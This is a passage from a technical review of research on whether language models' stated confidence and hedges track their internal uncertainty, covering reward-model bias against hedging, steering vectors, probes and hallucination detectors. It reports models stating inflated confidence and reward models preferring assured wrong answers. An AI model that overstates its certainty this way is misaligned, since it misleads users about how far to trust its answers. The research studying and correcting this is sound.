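Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace the confidence scores that models give when asked back to their training data. For each short question, they retrieved training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and others that shared words with the request for a score. They estimated each document's influence from gradients, which show how training on it would change the model's parameters. In OLMo2-13B, an open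 model, the question-and-answer documents were more influential in only 0.78 comparisons for every one in which the score-request documents were. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may be mimicking expressions of certainty. However, the ratio was 1.42 in the smaller OLMo2-7B and 1.16 in the older OLMo-7B, so in those models the question-and-answer documents were more influential more often.

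It is also doubtful whether we can learn much about the scores from the ratio. Leaving the model's score out of the calculation barely changed the results, which became 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. The researchers treat this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the method detects which documents resemble the prompt.

### From a rater's choice to a model's wording

Preference training then acts on the habits that imitation has left. Suppose a rater sees two answers about the bridge. One reads "The engineer was Thomas Reed", and the other "I think the engineer was Thomas Reed, but I am not certain". The rater can't check the name and finds the first answer slightly more helpful. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula by which a reward model learns from such choices. It minimises

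L = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where R is the score of a response and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If raters choose the plain wording in 55 of 100 comparisons between otherwise identical answers, the loss is lowest when the plain wording scores ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher.

That advantage is small, but reinforcement learning enlarges it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, without which the plain wording would eventually appear every time. With a penalty of strength β, the odds of the plain wording under the optimal model are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.20/β). At β = 0.05 this factor is about 55, so a model that began by hedging half the time would end up hedging about 2% of the time. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can lead a model to use the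 plain wording almost every time.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found evidence for each step in models from 2023 and earlier. They first examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Strengtheners, which express emphatic certainty, were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters preferred plain texts to strengthened ones by a similar margin.

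The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula above, a gap of 5.89 between a plain and a hedged response corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one, far beyond anything in the datasets. However, the test responses were only openings, such as "I think it's" in reply to a question about a capital city, without the name of the capital, so the scores may not carry over to a hedge in the middle of a full paragraph.

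Finally, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same models on multiple-choice questions, with prompts that mostly asked for an explanation or an expression of certainty. Before preference training, the models used more hedges than strengtheners, and after it they used more strengtheners. This fits the proposed chain, but raters may have rejected hedged texts in the datasets because they were worse answers in other respects.

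Later experiments avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed. Leng and colleagues took pairs of identical responses and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher score, even when the response was poor. Preference datasets rarely contain requests for such scores, so raters are unlikely to have taught this preference directly. The reward models seem to have generalized from favoring assured wording to favoring high confidence scores. On short multiple-choice questions, models also put most of their own confidence scores near the top of the scale after preference training, while their scores had been more widely spread before it.

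The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested five, including the leader of a public benchmark, on knowledge and reasoning questions. It compared answers stated flatly with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. A language model trained on these scores would lose reward for expressing doubt even when its answer was wrong.

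Much of this bias turned out to be easy to remove. The researchers built a direction p of length 1 from hedged and plain answers, by the same difference of averages that gave Gemma's steering vector, and subtracted the part of every activation h that lay along it:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

After this correction, each reward model still scored plain wording higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, but it scored hedged wording higher where it ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. So the penalty on hedges was largely a reaction to surface wording, as the style view predicts, and it hid a useful signal about when doubt is appropriate. That signal reflects what the reward model has learned, though, and the language model may have learned different things. The researchers also did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so how much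 its wording would change is unknown.

Leng and colleagues took that further step for confidence scores by teaching a reward model to prefer high scores on good responses and low scores on bad ones, then using it to train Llama3-8B. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training. Reward models therefore influence the confidence that language models state.

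### Instruction tuning, confidence and wording

Comparing models before and after training can also show whether their words change while their internal uncertainty stays the same. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) studied three pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, trained to follow requests. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the models for a numerical confidence score and measured the entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, of their probabilities over the answer options.

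Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, while accuracy changed unevenly. The strongest evidence for the style view comes from Llama-3.1. On elementary science questions, its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, but its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Its entropy fell only from 0.188 to 0.173, so the probabilities of its answers changed little. The new scores were still better calibrated, with expected calibration error falling from 33.0% to 8.5%, because the base model had been greatly underconfident.

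Other pairs are harder to explain as a change of tone alone. On commonsense questions, Mistral's average score rose from 47.9% to 92.2%, but its entropy also fell from 0.736 to 0.268 and its accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.2%. Training had therefore changed the model's probabilities as well as its wording. Some models also didn't sound certain after training. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5's average score on the commonsense questions was only 39.0%, although it answered 82.5% of them correctly.

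The researchers also sampled five written explanations for each answer. After instruction tuning, these explanations resembled one another more closely in all nine comparisons. On the commonsense questions, this held even when a model chose the same answer before and after tuning and the explanations had the same length. The variety of word pairs within the explanations fell in six comparisons and rose in three. Training can thus standardise how a model explains an answer without changing the answer. The researchers did not count hedges, so their results do not show whether expressions of doubt also became more uniform.

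### Why models also hedge too much

A penalty on hedges can explain why models sound too sure of themselves, but not why they also hedge on simple questions. To explain that, the style view needs a pressure towards hedging. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, suggests one. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers did not test this explanation, but like the penalty on hedges, it traces the model's wording to raters' preferences.

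The InstructGPT results also count against the strong claim in *The Polite Liar* that nothing in the reward depends on truth. When told to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the preference-trained models were better than the original GPT-3 at giving this reply instead of a confident falsehood. More recent preference data can explicitly reward well-placed doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes annotation instructions to check whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, and to distinguish vague doubt from doubt about the specific point that may be wrong. A language model trained on such judgements could still learn a style, but that style would have some connection to the facts.

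Over-hedging may also be a side effect of other biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models favour vague statements much more than people do, and a vague answer can be as noncommittal as a hedged one. Correcting a bias can also overshoot. Several of the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Training against overconfidence could similarly make models cautious about everything. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that models can respond to low confidence with longer and more heavily qualified answers, so a reward for length could preserve hedges that a penalty on doubt would remove. Nobody has yet shown how much each of these plausible causes contributes to over-hedging.

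If hedging is a learned style, it should also vary with the subject of a question, because human writers hedge more in some fields than in others. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in research articles and found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences. A model that copied these habits would sound more doubtful about history than about mathematics, even where it knew the history better. Ulmer and colleagues analyzed five commercial models and found that the models' expressions of uncertainty depended heavily on the domain and the conversational context.

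Political and emotional cues also seem to affect how models express doubt. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) asked seven models questions about human rights where the expected answer was full endorsement. Four of the models hedged more often for some identity groups than for others. This is hard to interpret as doubt about a fact, since the right was supposed to apply to every group. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people tend to do the opposite and hedge more when the consequences are serious.

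These results show that hedging varies with things other than factual doubt, but they do not show that topic affects hedging when internal uncertainty is held constant. A model might be less certain about history than about mathematics. Isolating the effect of topic would require comparing claims from different fields with the same measured uncertainty, such as a drug dose and a bridge's construction date that the model gives equally consistently across repeated samples. Developers could also prescribe caution on medical, legal or political questions, but the instruction to show humility in the InstructGPT guidelines was general, so it is poor evidence for topic-specific rules.

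### What a learned convention can tell a reader

The main reply to the style view is that hedging could be learned and still reflect internal uncertainty. Models also learn arithmetic from text, and their sums can still be right. People learn when to hedge too, and they do so out of politeness or to avoid blame as well as from doubt. Attentive listeners can allow for this and still learn something about the speaker's confidence. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants took "possible" to indicate a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

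Preference training does not necessarily destroy this information either. In the calculation above, training multiplied the odds of plain wording by 55 for every claim. Suppose the starting model hedged doubtful claims half the time and well-known ones one time in eleven. After training, it would hedge about 1.8% of the doubtful claims and 0.18% of the well-known ones. Hedges would be very rare but still about ten times as likely on a doubtful claim, so a uniform penalty can explain missing hedges without making the remaining ones meaningless. For those to be meaningless, as the style view holds, either the model's original hedging must have been unrelated to its uncertainty or training must have rewarded hedges on the wrong claims.

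Hedges do seem to carry some information about whether an answer is right. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53% of the time. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedges that models produced without being asked to. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for an unhedged one. Even so, the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, largely because three-quarters of the errors carried no hedge. A hedge is therefore a modest warning that an answer may be wrong, but the lack of one is little reason to trust the answer.

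The same study found that models did not clearly hedge more when they had to guess what a question referred to. Some prompts left out this information, and models that answered them anyway were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context before answering in only 5.7% of their attempts at the incomplete prompts. This fits the view that hedges depend more on how a question sounds than on whether the model is guessing.

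A model can hedge more on the claims it gets wrong even if its hedging is a learned style. Human writers probably hedge more about obscure bridges than about famous ones, and models probably make more mistakes about the obscure ones. A model that had copied the writers' habit would therefore hedge more on its errors without assessing its own answers. If it hedged about who engineered a bridge, a reader could infer that the bridge is obscure, which is useful, but not that the model is unsure of the engineer. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare claims that are equally obscure but differ in the model's internal uncertainty. If the model hedged more on the claims it was less sure of, a habit of hedging about obscure subjects could not explain the difference.

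## The view that models hold a better signal than the one they speak from

Neither the readout view nor the style view easily explains all the evidence. Gemma's ratings were slightly worse than its token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is unexpected if stated confidence simply reports a good self-assessment. But swapping an internal state between two questions changed the ratings, which should not happen if stated confidence is only a manner of writing. The separate-signal view is consistent with both results.

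This view claims that some internal measure predicts a model's errors better than its words do, and that a different variable controls the words. Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers have proposed several candidates for the second variable, including a general setting for how doubtful an answer sounds and a readiness to stand by an answer. They have tested these candidates almost entirely on short answers, and more often by requesting confidence scores than by examining hedges.

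### A direction that makes answers sound doubtful

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the variable behind doubtful wording. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters short factual questions and a prompt that encouraged expressions of uncertainty. A larger model then scored how doubtful each answer sounded (one minus its decisiveness). Using activations at the last token of each question, they built a steering vector that pointed from assured answers to doubtful ones, by the same difference of averages as in the Gemma experiments. They call this vector the verbal uncertainty feature. Adding it made the models' answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector built from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

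The feature is present before the model starts its answer, so it is a better candidate for explaining the hedge in "the bridge probably opened in 1874" than the rating signal in Gemma, which forms only after the answer.

Doubtful wording correlated only moderately with semantic entropy, and the correlation varied widely:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Refusals on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
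| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14% |

Some of the low correlations are probably an artefact of how semantic entropy treats refusals. If a model replies "I don't know" in every sample, it expresses high uncertainty, but its semantic entropy is zero because all the samples mean the same thing. This would lower the correlation most where refusals are common, as they were for two of the models on PopQA. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused far less often and its correlation was still only 0.15.

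The results also give the claim of a better internal signal less support than the correlations suggest. Ji and colleagues used doubtful wording and semantic entropy to predict which answers the three smaller models would get wrong. Wording did better in five of nine combinations of model and dataset, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen2.5 on PopQA. The scoring favours wording here, because it counts refusals as free of error and refusals are easy to recognise from their wording. Using both measures together usually improved the predictions, though often only slightly. The two therefore carry partly different information, but semantic entropy isn't always more useful.

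Next, the researchers used the feature to bring wording into line with semantic entropy. When they detected a likely error, they added the vector with a strength equal to the gap between the two measures, after rescaling:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

with negative values set to zero and large ones capped. This reduced confident errors by about 30% on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fell from 32.4% of answers to 22.3%. About two-thirds of that reduction came from answers that turned into refusals, and the rest from errors that the model now hedged. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

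Random vectors of the same strength also helped a little. On TriviaQA, they reduced Llama's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as much as the feature did (19.0%). The difference was much larger on NQ-Open, where random vectors reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2% and the feature reduced them to 26.2%.

The experiment shows that one direction can control how doubtful an answer sounds, but it provides less evidence about what sets that direction's value when nobody intervenes. The researchers supplied the link to semantic entropy themselves by measuring the entropy and using it to choose the steering strength. They note that doubtful answers other than refusals were rare before the intervention, so the direction may have more to do with whether a model answers at all than with the choice between "Thomas Reed" and "Thomas Reed, I think".

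### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

The confidence scores that models give when asked show a similar split. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) prompted a model to solve problems and, separately, to state only how confident it was that it could solve them. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts, then trained one linear probe to predict accuracy and another to predict the stated score. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

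To compare the probes, they computed the cosine similarity of their weights:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed for a good confidence score but fails to use it when it writes one.

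A cosine near zero is weak evidence for that conclusion. Two random directions in a hidden state of 5,376 numbers, the size of Gemma 3's, typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in either direction. More importantly, probes at right angles can still give closely related outputs. Their correlation is

corr = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ describes how the entries of the hidden state vary together. Imagine that two entries rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.8, and that each probe reads only one of them. The cosine between the probes is 0, but their outputs correlate at 0.8.

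Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this problem. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then removed one set at a time. A probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power after they removed the accuracy directions, and a probe for accuracy kept 72–96% after they removed the confidence directions. This is much better evidence that the two kinds of information are largely distinct, at least for linear probes.

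Even so, distinct information can come from a single mechanism. An early layer could detect that a name is familiar, and later layers could use that cue for both accuracy and stated confidence but write the results in different directions. To test for causal separation, researchers would need to steer along the accuracy direction and check that the stated score stays the same. Miao and Ungar steered only the confidence direction. When they did this while the model was also solving the problem, its accuracy fell as its stated confidence changed. The drop may be general damage from steering, but it doesn't suggest two independent systems.

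Their steering vector can show only so much about self-assessment because of how they built it. They compared activations for the same question under different instructions, some telling the model to be very cautious and others telling it to trust its reasoning. Keeping the question fixed removes differences in difficulty, but it also removes most of the reasons a model might have for being surer of one answer than another. The vector therefore largely captures the effect of an instruction about how confident to sound.

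Their most striking result came from a prompt that asked the model for both a solution and a confidence score. They computed an accuracy direction and a confidence direction from differences between average activations. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem, so the direction associated with higher confidence pointed away from the one associated with higher accuracy. These figures come from layers 21 and 15 respectively, but the cosine under the joint prompt was negative throughout.

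Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that a model may mistake the effort of a hard problem for engagement with it. However, the joint prompt asks for the score before the solution, and the activations come from the prompt's last token, before any reasoning has taken place. The reversal therefore shows that announcing a second task changes how these directions relate, but it is poor evidence about what happens during a long reasoning trace.

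Finally, the researchers used a probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each problem and steered its stated score towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen. So the activations contain enough information for much better calibrated scores. But the probe learned from an answer key, which the model doesn't have when it rates itself. The probe may have learned which kinds of problem the model tends to fail, even if the model made no such assessment itself.

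### Compressed scores and the effect of tone

Stated confidence can be weakly linked to internal confidence even when it depends on nothing else. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of 30 models found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual questions, describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model writes 9 out of 10 whether the probability of its answer is 0.6 or 0.95, readers can't tell the two cases apart from the score.

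Differences between model versions fit this explanation. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71, and the average correlation across the Qwen models compared fell from 0.34 to 0.22. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the scores became more varied and the correlation rose.

But compression can't explain why irrelevant remarks change the score. The researchers put short comments before questions to three base models. Praise for an earlier answer raised the average score from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with the answer's probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and nonsense about a toaster also raised the score and weakened the correlation. An instruction to report the probabilities from the model's final layer had no clear effect on the score or the correlation. So something other than the answer's probability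 must influence the score, and it changes with the tone of the conversation.

Instruction tuning had mixed effects. On classification tasks, it raised the expected calibration error of stated scores from 0.191 to 0.287. The correlation between stated scores and internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.172, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also compared ten base models with their tuned versions on two tasks with written answers, using semantic entropy as the internal measure. The tuned model had the stronger correlation in 18 of 20 comparisons. The average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.40 on TriviaQA and from −0.03 to 0.08 on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage.

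Tuned models can thus overstate their confidence more while ranking their answers better, which counts against the idea that training for tone simply destroys the connection. But the examples in these prompts had random confidence scores, and a base model that continues the pattern may give arbitrary scores of its own. Some of the apparent benefit of tuning could come from tuned models being less influenced by the examples. The written answers were also short, so we can't infer from the improvement how either kind of model hedges in an essay.

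### Ratings that predict what the model will do

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, makes a more specific proposal, that a model's confidence rating reflects its readiness to stand by its answer. The study is modeled on experiments in which a rodent makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up. In the first phase, which never mentions abstention, a model answers a question and rates its confidence in a separate request. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user or abstain.

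A rating can then predict two outcomes for the same answer: whether it is correct and whether the model will withhold it. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

Δ = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness).

When four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning, the median gap was +0.13 for ratings in ten categories and +0.02 for the probability of the chosen option. The ratings were also worse at identifying correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities.

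The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, with a median of +0.16 across four benchmarks, even though these models had their own reasoning traces in context when they gave the rating and made the decision. Their outputs were long, but the rating still concerned one final answer, and Kumaran did not examine hedges in the traces. The rating identified correct answers better than the available probability measure in four of seven comparisons. That measure misses much of the uncertainty spread over a trace, so these models may contain a better signal than their ratings, but this experiment did not find one.

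A gap alone doesn't prove that ratings track commitment. If a model abstains whenever its rating is below 60%, the rating will predict abstention perfectly, however well or badly it predicts the truth. Kumaran therefore took the ratings of the non-reasoning models and removed the part that the option probability could predict:

remainder = rating − (a + b × option probability),

where a and b are fitted numbers. If a rating were only a noisy measure of the evidence for an answer, the argument goes, this remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. In fact, it predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with one of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The reverse calculation gave a different pattern. The part of the option probability that the rating could not predict still predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

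The result doesn't rule out a noisy self-assessment. Suppose the model's evaluation of "Thomas Reed" is too high. If the decision to show the name depends on the same evaluation, the model will both rate the name too highly and choose to show it. The error will then predict the decision without predicting the truth, just as the remainder did. Only noise that affected the rating but not the decision would produce the result that Kumaran expected from a noisy measure. The analysis shows that ratings and decisions share something that adds little information about correctness, but it doesn't show whether that is readiness to commit or a shared error in self-assessment.

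The prompts may give the rating and the decision more in common. Both prompts show the model its "previous answer", whereas the option probability is measured when the model answers. If a model reacts to seeing an answer attributed to itself, that reaction will affect both the rating and the decision.

Activations provide evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of a rating. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state immediately after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The values along the decision direction formed two clusters. The smaller contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma later withheld.

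A probe at the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. Kumaran takes the increase after that point as a sign that readiness to commit emerges once the model has an answer. But the options are listed after the question, so some of the increase may come from reading them.

For the causal test, Kumaran built one steering vector from answers with high and low ratings and another from answers with high and low option probabilities, then removed from each vector the part that lay along the other. Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence with what remained of the rating vector made it abstain more often. Steering in the opposite direction had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 already abstained rarely. This test improves on the earlier abstention experiment in Gemma 3, whose steering vector contained a preference for answering over abstaining. What remained of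 the probability vector also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained, so the decision to abstain appears to depend on both signals.

*Wired for Overconfidence* supports part of this account with a different method. In Qwen2.5 3B, the researchers replaced a confidently wrong answer in the prompt with another answer and measured how much the model's preference for high scores fell. The true answer lowered it by 8.5 points on their scale and a plausible wrong one by 7.7, and both replacements implicated the same ten components. Confidence seemed to depend more on whether the answer was the model's original one than on whether it was true. However, the researchers had selected cases in which inserting the true answer sharply reduced confidence, so the cases were not typical. The components behind the score also overlapped little with those that retrieved the fact.

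### Whether hedges, abstentions and scores share components

Most of this evidence comes from scores, so it matters whether hedges depend on the same internal components. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared scores, hedges and abstention in Qwen3 4B. In one of their stories, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The model should say that the pencil "is" in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but that it "might" be if the story rules out only white.

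The model recognised certainty in every format but often missed uncertainty. It gave an assured answer in 14% of the uncertain stories when it answered in words, and in 27% when it could choose "I don't know". When it had to give a score from 1 to 5, it gave the maximum in 80% of the uncertain stories.

To find the components responsible for uncertain wording, the researchers used transcoders, which approximate part of a model's computation with many features, few of which are active at once. They selected the 20 features that contributed most to such wording. Switching these off reduced correct hedging from 99% to zero, while switching off the 20 features that contributed most to confident wording had no effect. This model seems to use confident wording by default and to need a small group of features to override that default and produce "might".

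The researchers then tripled the activity of the uncertainty features in the stories where the model had been wrongly certain:

| Format | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge in a sentence | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the features generalise across all three formats. The figures support this for hedges and, less strongly, for abstention, but hardly for scores, although the average score moved slightly in the right direction. The model gave the top score a probability of about 95% in these cases, so a shared signal may have been too weak to change the output. Alternatively, scores may depend mainly on other components.

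Boosting the features also raised accuracy on uncertain stories from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese, so they do more than trigger particular English words.

Still, the stories test only uncertainty that comes from the text. The story doesn't settle where the pencil is, so "it might be in the blue box" is the correct answer, and a model can be entirely sure of it. This may also explain some of the high scores, since the model had to say how confident it was about the answer to a yes/no question, and it could be fully confident that the story doesn't settle it. Doubt about who designed a bridge, by contrast, concerns the model's own knowledge. The same features might produce "might" in both cases, but the experiment can't show what would activate them when the doubt comes from the model's memory.

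Until someone runs this comparison on factual questions, results about scores may not apply to hedges. Ji and colleagues' feature and Kumaran's post-answer signal could be parts of one system, but they come from different models, positions in the text and forms of expression.

### A real self-assessment that tracks the wrong thing

The commitment account describes what a model's evaluation of its answer tracks, so it is compatible with cached retrieval, which describes when that evaluation happens and how the result reaches the rating. The swap experiments in Gemma 3 showed that a stored state influences the rating, but they would have given the same result whether that state tracked the truth or the model's tendency to keep its answer.

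Suppose a model names Thomas Reed as the bridge's engineer. The name suits the period and the profession, so the model's internal evaluation of the answer is high. It stores that evaluation, gives a high rating when asked and shows the answer to the user. The rating and the decision to show the answer both reflect a real internal state. But if Reed is the wrong engineer, the evaluation may miss the error because the name is plausible. The name's token probability would have been a better warning, because it was only modest after the model also gave probability to other names.

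On this reading, ratings do report something internal, as the readout view holds, but the reported variable can be a poorer guide to the truth than another internal variable, as the separate-signal view holds. How much the two variables differ seems to depend on the model. In Gemma 4, the steering vectors for ratings and option probabilities had cosines between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers. In Gemma 3, the cosines reached about 0.80, and Kumaran did not try to steer with the parts that differed. The vectors' similarity doesn't settle whether they share a cause, just as the low cosines between probes didn't, but it is a reason not to assume that every model keeps two separate signals.

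If the commitment account is right, a model writing a long answer may leave out the claims it is least ready to stand by, because it can choose what to include. The claims that remain would then mostly have high commitment, and hedges that tracked commitment would be rare, even where repeated samples disagreed about the date or the engineer. Nobody has tested this, because these experiments gave the model a question it had to answer and then asked only about that answer.

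## Whether the internal measures agree across a long output

All three views assume that a model has an internal uncertainty that its words can match or fail to match. But different measures of that uncertainty can disagree about the same claim, so a hedge can match one measure and contradict another. When that happens, it is unclear what it would mean for the hedge to reflect the model's internal uncertainty.

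### One sentence, three measurements

Suppose the answer about the bridge contains the sentence "It opened in 1874 and has five arches." The year is right, but the bridge has seven arches. The values in this table are invented:

| Word | Token-level entropy | Sampling consistency | Chance of being correct, from a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 1.61 | No claim to check | No claim to check |
| "1874" | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
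| "five" | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The entropy is highest at "It", where the model has five equally good ways to begin the sentence and no fact is at stake. For whole answers, entropy splits exactly into doubt about the meaning and freedom of wording:

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text | meaning).

Liang and colleagues found that the second term correlated only weakly with correctness on short trivia questions. One remedy is claim-conditioned probability. *U-Space* (2026) describes it as separating doubt about a claim from variation in how the model expresses it. For example, the alternative "1876" counts against "1874" because it changes the claim, but a synonym does not count against the word it would replace.

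Sampling consistency misses the error at "five" because the model repeats it in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such errors self-consistent, and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) notes that they look statistically like solid knowledge. Arguably the measure still reflects the model's uncertainty here, since the model may have high confidence in a false claim.

Only the probe flags the five arches. But the probe may have learned in training that models often miscount the parts of obscure structures, and the model may not use that pattern when it chooses its words.

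Such disagreements are common in real data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe on short trivia questions. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.34 to 0.54. Semantic entropy was better at finding errors in Llama 3.2 (an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.813), and the probe was better in Qwen3 (0.888 against 0.844). Many of Qwen3's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy near zero, but the probe often assigned the wrong ones a higher risk than the right ones. The probe used the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated an answer.

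### Finding invented names in long answers

The best evidence on probes in long text comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for long answers with as many names, dates and other specifics as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle, and the researchers counted the last two as invented.

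These labels are useful but noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Items that a search can't settle are also likely to be obscure, so a probe may partly learn to recognise obscurity.

The linear probe reads the hidden state at every token, near the end of the network, and an item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The training rewards the probe for finding at least one suspicious token in an invented item, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own layers. The table gives the AUROC for separating invented items from supported ones, or wrong answers from right ones on the short questions:

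| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.3 70B, long | Llama 3.3 70B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | 0.742 | 0.938 | 0.712 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.910 | 0.714 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.918 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.905 | 0.983 |

For the smaller model, token-level entropy outperforms the linear probe on short answers but trails it by 0.11 on long ones. A ranking of measures based on trivia questions therefore may not hold for essays.

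The request for many examples may explain part of the drop. A model listing Victorian engineers could give any of dozens of names it has learned well, so its entropy is high at each name even if every candidate would be correct. Ignoring differences in phrasing doesn't remove this entropy, because the names differ in content.

The probes miss some errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported items, the linear probe for the 70-billion-parameter model detects 65% of the invented ones and the LoRA probe detects 72%. Both are meant to detect invented items, so they can also miss a false relationship between two real people.

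### Whose uncertainty a probe detects

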